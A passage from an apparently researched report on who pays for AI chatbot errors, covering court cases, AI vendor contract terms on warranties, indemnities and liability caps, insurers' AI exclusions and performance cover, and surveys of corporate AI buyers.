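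Lawyers' advice to their clients is weaker evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. DLA Piper recommends testing, monitoring and auditing chatbots. SKW Schwarz mentions product design, the logic of answers, disclaimers and complaint procedures. Vetrugno recommends better oversight by company boards. None of them tells companies to choose a more accurate model, although a company that tests its chatbot properly may end up doing so. The most useful suggestion for accuracy is in the Munich judgment itself, which suggests comparing each overview with its sources. A developer that built such a check to avoid lawsuits would also improve answers about people who will never sue.

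Disclaimers remain the cheapest response, but how well they protect developers is unsettled. Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles, but it still lost. The Munich court stressed that the overview contained no warning, so a developer has some room to argue that a prominent one would have made a difference. A warning prominent enough to satisfy a court may also drive some users to a rival product that sounds more certain. A small notice at the bottom of the screen avoids that loss but is less likely to persuade a judge that the reader understood it.

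This evidence comes from a handful of disputes, which are far from a random sample of chatbot errors. Somebody noticed each error, and in the chatbot and overview cases the text survived in a screenshot, transcript or printout. Moffatt pursued C$650.88 for fifteen months, which few passengers would do. Errors that discourage people from claiming what they are owed hardly appear, and neither do cases in which the company apologised and paid at once or settled quietly. Starbuck sued Meta over similar statements before he sued Google, but Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on what its model had written. Firms that already use an accurate model, or check their chatbot's answers carefully, are likely to be missing from the law reports because their chatbots make fewer errors, which is also why they would be the most interesting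 to study.

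## What AI contracts say about who pays for errors

A deployer that loses in court, as Air Canada did, can try to recover the money from the chatbot's vendor. Its chances depend mostly on their contract, especially on three types of clause. A *warranty* is a promise that the product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not. An *indemnity* is a promise to pay for specified losses of the other party or legal claims against it, typically claims by outsiders. A *liability cap* limits the total that one party can owe the other.

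The liability cap matters only if the deployer first shows that the vendor broke a warranty or some other duty, or that an indemnity covers the claim. Contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and damaged goodwill, so a deployer can prove a breach of warranty and still recover nothing for the customers it lost.

### One claim, from the airline to the developer

Suppose an airline pays a vendor $100,000 a year for a chatbot, and the vendor spends $30,000 of that on a developer's model. The chatbot misstates the refund rules to thousands of passengers, and their claims cost the airline $2 million. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a law firm's commentary, puts the usual cap on a vendor's liability at twelve months of fees. Under that cap, the vendor owes the airline at most $100,000, or 5% of the loss. If the developer's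 contract with the vendor has the same cap, the vendor can recover at most $30,000. If both pay the maximum, the airline bears $1.9 million of the loss, the vendor $70,000 and the developer $30,000, or 1.5%.

Even this is optimistic for the airline, because it assumes that each claim succeeds up to the cap. The airline has to show that the false answers broke a promise in its contract. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, but it does not guarantee accurate output and makes the customer responsible for checking it. If the documentation warns that the model can make mistakes, a model that makes them still matches its documentation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty that output is accurate, complete or free of errors. A vendor that buys on such terms would probably recover nothing for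 false refund advice, and the airline would probably recover nothing either if the vendor sold to it on the same terms.

Some vendors pass these terms on. Anthropic requires its business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, a page in Law Insider's database of contract clauses, lists three software contracts that pass this warning on to the vendor's customers. The airline could repeat it to passengers, but the Air Canada tribunal did not expect a passenger to check one part of a website against another, so the airline may be left with the risk.

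The passengers have not signed the contract between the vendor and the developer, so its cap does not stop them from suing the developer directly. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over the customer's applications, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. If passengers somehow won the $2 million from OpenAI, it could demand all of it from the vendor, which earns $100,000 a year from the airline. A small vendor could not pay that much, so OpenAI would be left with most of the loss. The current version, dated January 2026, keeps the twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the clause that still exempts indemnities. Anthropic asks its customers to cover less, namely claims about their own inputs and about uses that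 break Anthropic's rules.

Microsoft goes further when a failure could kill or injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage. It warns that it did not design its online services for such uses, and a customer that goes ahead must cover the resulting claims against Microsoft without limit, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for what an AI agent does on their behalf, including its purchases, and for supervising it.

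A liability cap tied to fees also shrinks when prices fall. If a developer halves its prices, it halves the most it can owe a customer whose usage stays the same, even though a wrong answer costs that customer as much as before.

### How common these terms are

TermScout, a company that assesses and certifies technology contracts, has compared AI vendors' terms with those in software-as-a-service (SaaS) contracts, under which customers pay for access to software online. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, 2025), written for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, reports the results.

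| What the contract does | AI vendors | SaaS contracts generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises compliance with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual-property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

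Mack describes "a sampling of contracts" but does not say how many there were, how TermScout chose them or whether customers had negotiated them. If all the AI percentages are calculated from the same number of contracts, the sample contains at least 24, because no smaller number produces all of them after rounding. The sample could be far larger. If it was 24, the difference in vendors' liability caps is less than two contracts, and each 17% represents four. With four out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%, so the gap in documentation warranties would probably be real, but the gap in promises of legal compliance might be due to chance.

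Mack reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability but gives no typical size for the caps. The published terms of OpenAI and Anthropic set them at twelve months' fees, although the 88% figure is widely repeated with the claim that the caps are one month's fees.

Liability caps are evidently not specific to AI, since ordinary software contracts have included them for years. AI contracts differ more in their warranties, and that may matter more for the choice between models, because a guarantee is one of Akerlof's remedies for a market in which buyers cannot see quality. A vendor whose chatbot is wrong in 0.5% of conversations can safely promise an error rate below 1%, while one whose chatbot is wrong in 2% cannot. If neither promises anything, the airline loses an easy way to tell them apart. Mack reports that vendors say AI's probabilistic nature makes a rigid warranty hard to enforce.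 That is a fair objection to promising that every answer will be right, but a much weaker one to promising an error rate, which is already a statement about probability.

### The exception for copyright

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all protect business customers against one kind of claim, that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces Google's clause, and Google Cloud lists the services the clause covers, including its Gemini models and the AI features in Google Workspace.

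| Company | What the indemnity covers | Must the customer leave filters on? | Some other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Output of the products it lists as covered | Yes, and customers who can configure the safety systems must take further steps | Uses the customer should know are likely to infringe, trademark claims |
| Google Cloud | Unmodified output of listed services that the customer pays for | Yes, and the customer must not disregard citations or instructions | Use after the rights holder has complained, trademark claims |
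| OpenAI | Output from its programming interface and from ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, and the customer must use the relevant citation and safety features | Modified output, beta services, trademark claims |
| Anthropic | Paid use of its services, including the data behind the models, and output | No explicit condition, though a customer's breach of the agreement can end the protection | Modified output, patented inventions in the output, trademark claims |

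None of the four covers a false statement. If an airline's chatbot reproduces a page of a travel writer's guidebook and the writer sues, the developer may have to defend the airline and pay the damages. If the chatbot falsely tells passengers that a charter company has gone bankrupt and the company sues, the airline has to defend itself and pay any damages.

The copyright promises are valuable where they apply. Honigman warns that most vendors' liability caps also limit what they pay under an indemnity, but Anthropic exempts its indemnity from the cap, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement does the same for its indemnity on output. Both companies therefore accept unlimited liability for some of what their models write.

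Developers probably accept copyright risk but refuse the risk of errors because copyright is easier to control. The developer chose the training data, which customers cannot inspect, and a filter can compare output with a collection of protected works, but nobody has a complete collection of true statements to check for errors. The cost of an error also depends heavily on how the deployer uses the model. A wrong baggage allowance costs an airline a small refund, while a wrong dose could cost a hospital millions. A developer that accepted the risk of errors and sold both customers the same model at the same price would have to insure both.

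The conditions on these indemnities influence how deployers behave, and Microsoft describes its conditions in the most detail. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* apply to customers who build their own products on Azure OpenAI Service, its platform for OpenAI's models, or on other services with adjustable safety systems. The customer must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied material, and deal with any significant copying that continues. It must also keep a report of the test results to show Microsoft if someone sues. For open-ended writing on Azure OpenAI, the customer must block text that matches protected works and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. For code, the customer may label a match instead of blocking it, but must then comply with the cited licence. When Microsoft announces a new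 requirement for an existing product, customers normally have six months to comply.

An airline could meet all these requirements with a chatbot that invents refund periods, because the tests check for copied material and hallucinations usually aren't copied. This is another form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. If the airline's engineers have two weeks for testing, the indemnity gives them a reason to spend that time on copying, because a report on accuracy would not help the airline qualify. The conditions may still improve accuracy incidentally. The customer has to leave citations on, which makes answers easier for users to check, and a company that has set up a testing routine can add questions about refunds with little extra work.

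The filters flag wording that is too close to a source, whereas the Munich judges objected to claims that no source contained. A good paraphrase avoids both problems, but one that carelessly adds claims passes the filter and creates the legal problem that Google had in Munich.

### What large buyers negotiate

Large customers use published terms as a starting point for negotiation. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, an April 2026 post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that more deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to put things right when output falls short. Sophisticated buyers are also pressing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results. According to Morgan Lewis, vendors resist some of these terms, but the balance is slowly shifting toward buyers, at least in deals where AI performs critical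 tasks.

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists audit rights as a clause that is becoming standard. Its suggested compromise allows one audit a year, which covers the model's design and the sources of its training data only if there is evidence of a breach. The guide lists accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations as provisions that buyers and suppliers still dispute.

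ThoughtRiver's proposed compromise on accuracy shows how much such a warranty can leave out. The supplier promises that the system will substantially meet documented benchmarks over a statistically significant sample. If performance falls materially short, for example by more than 10%, the customer can ask for a fix. If the supplier doesn't provide one within 30 days, the customer can end that part of the contract and get a refund. Suppose the benchmark is 95% correct answers. A shortfall of 10% of that figure lowers accuracy to 85.5%, so the error rate can nearly triple, from 5% to 14.5%, before the customer has any remedy. Because that remedy is a repair or a refund, the airline would still have to seek compensation for its $2 million loss under another part of the contract.

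Such a clause can still reveal errors that no passenger reports if the airline measures accuracy on a random sample of real conversations. If the contract instead uses a fixed list of questions, the vendor can tune the chatbot to those questions, so it matters a lot who draws the sample.

Loeb's *AI Contracting* reports that in-house lawyers at two roundtables in Chicago in July 2026 found some once-routine protections in technology contracts harder to get when the product involves AI. These include unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality and exceptions to clauses that exclude liability for indirect losses. Whether a company got them often depended on the size and timing of the deal and the value of the relationship.

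This does not necessarily contradict Morgan Lewis. Vendors may be agreeing to measurable performance promises while refusing to take on more financial liability. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a checklist for buyers, is consistent with this. It recommends asking vendors to warrant that outputs will be accurate and, if possible, to indemnify the customer for inaccurate ones. It adds that a vendor may refuse the indemnity, and suggests that buyers use that as leverage to negotiate error detection or human review. ThoughtRiver says that suppliers will not yet accept liability for output.

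Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, written for AI start-ups, reports that large customers now commonly try to make their AI vendors bear the risk of hallucinations and harmful output. It advises start-ups to limit any indemnity to the fees in the contract or a reasonable multiple of them. A start-up that accepts unlimited liability may find it harder to get insurance, and investors may object when it next raises money. A start-up that is confident in its product might therefore refuse to guarantee it, even if the guarantee would probably cost little.

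All of this evidence comes from practitioners. Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot check a claim that "more" of them contain accuracy thresholds, and none of these lawyers says how many deals they have in mind. Clients who hire a large law firm to negotiate a software purchase are not typical buyers. The firms also sell the negotiating help that they describe as increasingly necessary, and a checklist shows what a lawyer would like a client to obtain, which may be far from what clients get. Still, these lawyers read contracts that researchers never see, and buyers' and vendors' lawyers both describe arguments over liability for output. This is decent evidence that some buyers obtain accuracy terms, but very little evidence of how many do or whether a vendor has ever paid under one.

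### Who has a reason to prevent the error

On one reading, these contracts simply shield developers from the cost of their models' mistakes. Honigman complains that the deployer bears the liability despite having the least control over the technology. In the $2 million example, a developer able to prevent the loss would have saved at most $30,000 by preventing all of it.

The airline's $1.9 million loss gives it a strong reason to buy a more reliable chatbot. If the vendor had reimbursed everything, the airline would have cared much less about which model it used or whether anyone checked the answers, a problem known as moral hazard. The airline can also hurt the vendor more by leaving than by suing. If the vendor makes a profit of $40,000 a year on the contract, that income is worth $800,000 at an interest rate of 5% under Klein and Leffler's reasoning, eight times the cap. A start-up vendor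 that discounts future income at 50% a year would value it at only $80,000, less than the cap.

Which reading is right depends largely on whether deployers can tell how reliable different models are. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, each of which loses $20,000 a year to the model's errors. For $5 million, the developer could halve those errors and save its customers $10 million in the first year. If customers can verify the improvement, each will pay up to $10,000 more for the model. The developer could charge each an extra $6,000 and make a $1 million profit on the improvement, even if it owes no damages for errors. If customers cannot verify the improvement, they will not pay extra, and the developer has no reason to spend the $5 million unless it has to reimburse more than half of their losses.

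In this example, the missing accuracy warranty protects the developer. The cap has no effect, because each customer's loss is smaller than its yearly fees. For routine errors, which make up most of a chatbot's mistakes, the missing warranty probably matters more than the caps that lawyers and commentators complain about. Caps matter in rare disasters, where a deployer may be unable to pay and a developer's share could be far below 5%.

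Deployers who bear the cost of errors can also reduce it without buying a better model, for instance by using the human review and warnings that the developers' terms encourage. Human review is sometimes the cheapest way to prevent an error, and in those cases it makes sense to leave the cost with the deployer.

An accuracy threshold would help most where the shield does the most harm, because it makes someone measure errors that the buyer would otherwise never see. But the buyer has to keep measuring. The lawyers at Loeb's roundtables reported that companies spent a lot of time negotiating AI terms, but that oversight tends to fall off after they sign. Many had no clear process for checking whether the vendor was keeping its promises.

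## What insurers exclude, cover and require

An airline that recovers little from its chatbot vendor may still be able to claim on its own insurance. Insurers lose money when the companies they cover make expensive mistakes, so they have reason to encourage care. They can charge riskier customers more, or set a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. They can also make particular precautions a condition of cover, inspect a customer's systems, or refuse to insure that customer.

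Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured customer has less to lose from errors. Both effects appear in the earlier example of an airline choosing between two models. Model A costs $20,000 more than model B but makes a quarter as many errors. If 1% of errors lead to a $650 claim, A produces 50 claims and B produces 200.

| Insurance | Airline's cost with A | Airline's cost with B | Cheaper choice |
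|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52,500 | $130,000 | A, by $77,500 |
| Full cover, $100,000 premium for either model | $120,000 | $100,000 | B, by $20,000 |
| Same premium, airline pays the first $100 of each claim | $125,000 | $120,000 | B, by $5,000 |
| Same premium, airline pays the first $200 of each claim | $130,000 | $140,000 | A, by $10,000 |
| Full cover, premium 20% above expected claims | $59,000 | $156,000 | A, by $97,000 |

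If the insurer covers every claim at a flat premium, the airline buys B, which leads to four times as many claims as A would. With a deductible, the airline buys A only if the deductible is more than about $133 a claim, because A costs $20,000 more and prevents 150 claims. Basing the premium on risk also gets the airline to buy A, without a deductible, but the insurer has to know that B makes four times as many errors.

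### When insurance reduces harm

Trout proposes a test for whether insurers reduce harm overall. He compares the result with the care a firm would take without insurance, given its legal liability, its competitors and its own interests. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more of it than moral hazard adds. In the table, risk-based pricing only returns the airline to the choice it would have made without insurance. An insurer can improve on that choice only when something has already made the firm less careful than it should be.

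Suppose a judgment-proof vendor, a start-up with $50,000 in assets, has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 million in damages. The expected damages are $20,000 a year, but the vendor can lose only its $50,000, so its own expected loss is just $500 a year. An insurer that charged $20,000 a year, and less for a safer product, would give the vendor a reason to make improvements it would otherwise ignore. The vendor won't choose to pay $20,000 to remove a $500 risk, so someone has to require the policy. Trout has a government mandate in mind, but large customers can also require insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance.

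Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems, but he writes that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. He thinks insurers can help firms prove the quality of their products even when the victims are customers, because an insurer with money at stake has a reason to check.

### What the new exclusions remove

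Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a 2026 study by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies. AIUC has an interest in this finding because it sells explicit AI cover. If the figure is roughly right, many deployers resemble the airline with the flat premium, because their insurers may have to pay for AI errors without having charged for the risk.

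Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove this cover with standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts policy forms for the industry. ISO offers three optional endorsements (policy amendments) on generative AI. Insurance Journal published Verisk's descriptions of them in July.

| Endorsement | Type of cover it amends | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
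|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. If an airline's chatbot falsely announces that a charter company has gone bankrupt, the airline would have to pay for the lawsuit itself under either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. If the chatbot's bad advice about packing lithium batteries leads to a fire, CG 40 47 would remove cover for the injuries and damage, but CG 40 48 would not.

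None of the three would make much difference to a case like Moffatt's. General liability insurance does not normally cover the purely financial loss of a passenger who pays too much for a ticket. That loss fits better under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that cover directors, officers and fiduciaries. CSIS reports that it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so Berkley could refuse to pay merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to the customer's own policies and procedures on AI. An airline would therefore get no more cover by having careful procedures for checking its chatbot.

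Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied to state regulators in 2026 to use AI exclusions, and cites an April news report that regulators had approved over 80% of requests. But AIG, one of the applicants, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 "exclusion records" in force in August. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) said the ISO wording was already in use on thousands of general liability policies. Even several thousand policies would be a small share of the American market, where millions of businesses buy liability cover.

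A blanket exclusion applies equally to models A and B, so the airline pays every claim whichever it chooses. As in the first row of the earlier table, it gains $77,500 by choosing A. This rewards accuracy more than silent cover at a flat premium does, so insurers' withdrawal may strengthen deployers' reasons to buy reliable models. But the airline has to find out for itself that A is better. An insurer that charged less for A would reveal this through its premiums, whereas one that excludes both models has no reason to collect the information. If the airline can't tell the models apart, it may drop its chatbot, and neither developer would make the sale.

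Insurers exclude AI partly because they cannot see how their customers use it. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which concluded that insurers collect little data on AI use when they decide whom to cover. Insurers also fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The insurer might reasonably prefer customers spread across several models to customers who all use the most reliable one.

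CSIS probably overstates how far insurers have gone when it describes them as regulating AI by withdrawing from it. It relies partly on a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But not every policy needs to cover every risk. Cyber insurance, for example, does not need to cover discrimination in hiring if employment insurance already does. If exactly one kind of policy fully covered each risk, the table would still show 98 exclusions.

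Some insurers are adding AI cover. CSIS reports that the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) describes a further addition to CFC's intellectual property policy in September. In November, Cowbell began selling small firms a separate policy for liability arising from AI agents, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026).

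### Policies that pay for AI errors

| Insurer | What it checks beforehand | What leads to payment | Reported limit | Does the premium depend on measured errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | How the customer built and monitors the model, and its past performance | Performance below an agreed level, or in some versions a lawsuit | €15 million through its partner Mosaic | Yes, according to Munich Re |
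| Armilla | Unclear | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | $25 million | Unclear |
| AIUC | Tests and an audit under its AIUC-1 standard | Can include false information given to a customer | $50 million | Unclear |

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The company first looks for weaknesses in how the customer developed the model, such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then estimates from past performance how likely the model is to fall short. Munich Re says the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. This is the most direct public evidence that an insurer charges less for a more reliable model, but it comes from marketing material, not a policy or price list.

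Some AI insurance policies pay without a lawsuit. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy Munich Re offers with Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer, pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the AI provider and its customer agreed on in advance. In another example, Munich Re reviews a bank's model for valuing homes and covers the loss if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

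Because these policies depend on measured performance, they can account for errors that no passenger notices, which liability insurance cannot easily do. In an earlier variation of the airline example, model B sounded so certain that it led to fewer claims than the more accurate model A. An insurer that paid only for claims would therefore charge less for B. CSIS reports that Testudo, another specialist insurer, uses lawsuits as the trigger for coverage, which exposes it to this problem.

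An accuracy target has a different weakness, which is that it rewards a model for performing as promised, however modest the promise. Suppose A's vendor guarantees an error rate below 1% and the model's actual rate is usually 0.5%, while B's vendor guarantees a rate below 4% and the actual rate is usually 2%. Both models stay well within their targets, so an insurer might charge similar premiums. Such pricing favours predictability more than accuracy. The airline still benefits, because it can compare the two guarantees and knows that an insurer will pay if either model misses its target. A start-up's own warranty would be worth much less if the company could not afford to honour it.

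AIUC combines insurance with a certificate for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Limebear describes the process in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written on behalf of ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that has passed it. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of simulated attacks and difficult requests (5,835 tests for ElevenLabs' agents), and an auditor then decides whether to certify it. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit each year. ElevenLabs says companies can now insure against errors such as an agent giving a customer false information, which is the kind of error that lost Air Canada its case.

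Only four of the standard's 51 requirements concern reliability. They require safeguards against hallucinations, limits on unsafe use of connected software, and outside testing of both. Another group of requirements includes controls against deceptive output. Most of the rest deal with matters such as privacy, security and misuse, so an airline should not treat the certificate as an accuracy rating. Companies that build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. Either the platform already supplied good safeguards or the standard requires little of deployers.

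AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so the company has relevant expertise. But it also has a commercial reason to certify companies that want cover. Having to pay claims would discourage it from certifying bad agents, but specialist firms often pass that risk to others. Armilla, for example, sells policies backed by two Lloyd's syndicates.

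None of these insurers appears to publish its claims record, so outsiders cannot tell how often the policies pay or whether certified or inspected systems cause fewer losses. The policies' limits would easily cover the airline's $2 million loss from the previous section, but model developers face much larger losses. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. For now, insurers probably have more influence over deployers and vendors than over model developers.

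### The lesson of cyber insurance

Companies have bought insurance against hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that this insurance did little to make them more secure. Many companies kept attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums afterwards. They assessed customers with long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but often not whether the encryption was set up properly. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry rather than on these answers, so a company that improved its security often got no discount.

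Insurers also struggled to learn which precautions worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards the company had, in case an opponent used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers may help AI companies limit their liability without making their systems safer. In the airline's case, an insurer might require a prominent disclaimer, which could help in court, but ignore the chatbot's accuracy. Trout's 2025 article cites similar failures collected by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), including insurers that charged too little to win market share.

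In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on some precautions to require, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press also says that insurers' worries made this precaution standard. Trout adds that insurers have priced new risks well with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

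Multi-factor authentication is a good example for Trout, but an unusually easy one, because an insurer can check whether a company uses it and it helps almost any company. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that experts agree on little about AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. The nuclear insurers dealt with a small number of plants that they could inspect closely.

Trout is more convincing when he argues that insurers can test AI systems cheaply. If 0.1% of errors lead to claims, an insurer that waits for claims will see 5 from model A and 20 from model B after a million conversations with each. If it instead spends an afternoon asking each model 1,000 passenger questions with known answers, it can expect to find 5 errors from A and 20 from B. Such tests make refund advice much easier to assess than a company's defences against hackers, although Schwarcz and Wolff list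 incorrect advice from chatbots among the risks that insurers will find hard to model.

Insurers may still choose not to test. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers kept their questionnaires partly because more thorough checks would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding competitor. CSIS reports that Beazley, which now offers AI cover, asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, an approach that looks similar to the cyber questionnaires. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans much closer checks. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk.

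Trout also argues that crude premiums have some value, because companies that use AI more pay more, which gives them a reason to limit their use. That may reduce the total number of errors, but an airline that pays the same premium per conversation for both models has no additional reason to choose A. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers need help from governments, particularly rules that make companies disclose incidents.

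### A simulated market for AI insurance

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (August 2026) simulated how insurance might affect the use of AI in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*. Their market had 300 companies, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer, and ran for 300 simulated days. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the companies' decisions and negotiated their contracts. The researchers had an AI agent carry out office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and used fixed rules to convert its failures into losses. They ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, matching the starting conditions in each pair.

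With insurance, 84.38% of companies were using AI at the end, compared with 74.97% without insurance. Across the three runs, 4 companies went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without it. However, total losses from AI seem to have been higher with insurance. Insurers paid $4.70 million in claims and companies bore another $3.08 million in insurable losses, for a total of about $7.8 million. Without insurance, companies bore $4.64 million. If these figures count losses the same way, insurance made AI failures easier to survive but increased total losses, probably because more companies used AI for longer.

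The simulation does not show whether insurance favours reliable AI. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so they could not measure whether insured companies became less careful. They report vendors' market shares only for runs with insurance. In those runs, the vendor with the fewest task errors had a smaller share than two of its rivals, but it also carried a higher risk of severe losses.

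A simulation with language-model agents can show what follows from its assumptions, for instance that a quick payout can keep a company solvent after a bad loss, but not how strongly real companies would respond. Qwen3-8B may be biased towards insurance because its training data describes insurance as prudent. Some of the researchers' checks confirm only that the program followed its own rules. For example, they tested whether companies considered a limited number of vendors, but the program never showed a company more than three. Comparing each vendor's market share with and without insurance would at least show whether insurance moved the simulated buyers towards the more reliable products.

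## What corporate and government buyers ask for and what they buy

Companies and public bodies can favour reliable AI without help from courts or insurers, by asking for it before they sign a contract and switching suppliers if they don't get it. What they ask for is easier to find out than what they reward, because they answer surveys and publish purchasing rules but seldom explain why they chose one model over another.

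### What executives say they want

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveys large companies each year about their AI purchases. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Of these companies, 65% prefer to buy AI from an established supplier when it offers a suitable product. The executives cited trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing as reasons.

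The executives' trust in familiar suppliers may partly be a judgement about reliability. On Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a software company with decades of repeat business has more to lose from a bad product than a start-up does, so an airline that cannot measure quality can sensibly buy from a company it already knows. But they may equally have meant that they trust the supplier with their data. Preferring a familiar supplier is also only loosely related to choosing a model. Microsoft's Copilot leads in workplace chat among the surveyed companies, and Microsoft originally built it on OpenAI's models. A company that buys Copilot because its staff already use Word leaves the choice of model to Microsoft.

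The sample is small, and a survey company picked the participants from its own database. Even if 100 executives had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 74%.

Other surveys are larger, but their sponsors also have something to sell. Dataiku, whose software lets companies run several models side by side, based its figures on a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers (CIOs). IDC (2026) gathered 3,120 responses for the computer maker Lenovo. Info-Tech, which advises IT departments, surveyed 551 senior leaders for its *AI Adoption & Impact Study* (2026).

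| Survey | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 65% prefer established suppliers | Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups, which would gain from the opposite result |
| Dataiku | 55% have switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs | Sells software that makes switching easier |
| IDC | Privacy, compliance and security are the top reason for running AI on a company's own premises | Lenovo sells the equipment |
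| Info-Tech | 80% prefer buying AI to building it, including 42% who would turn to existing suppliers | Sells research and advice to buyers |

These surveys asked different questions, so their results can't be combined to rank accuracy against cost, security and capability. The results on cost seem to conflict. The CIOs in Dataiku's survey switched models mainly to save money, while Info-Tech's respondents named cost reduction as the primary goal of only 11% of their most successful AI uses. Both can be true if companies adopt AI to do something new and then look for the cheapest model that can do it.

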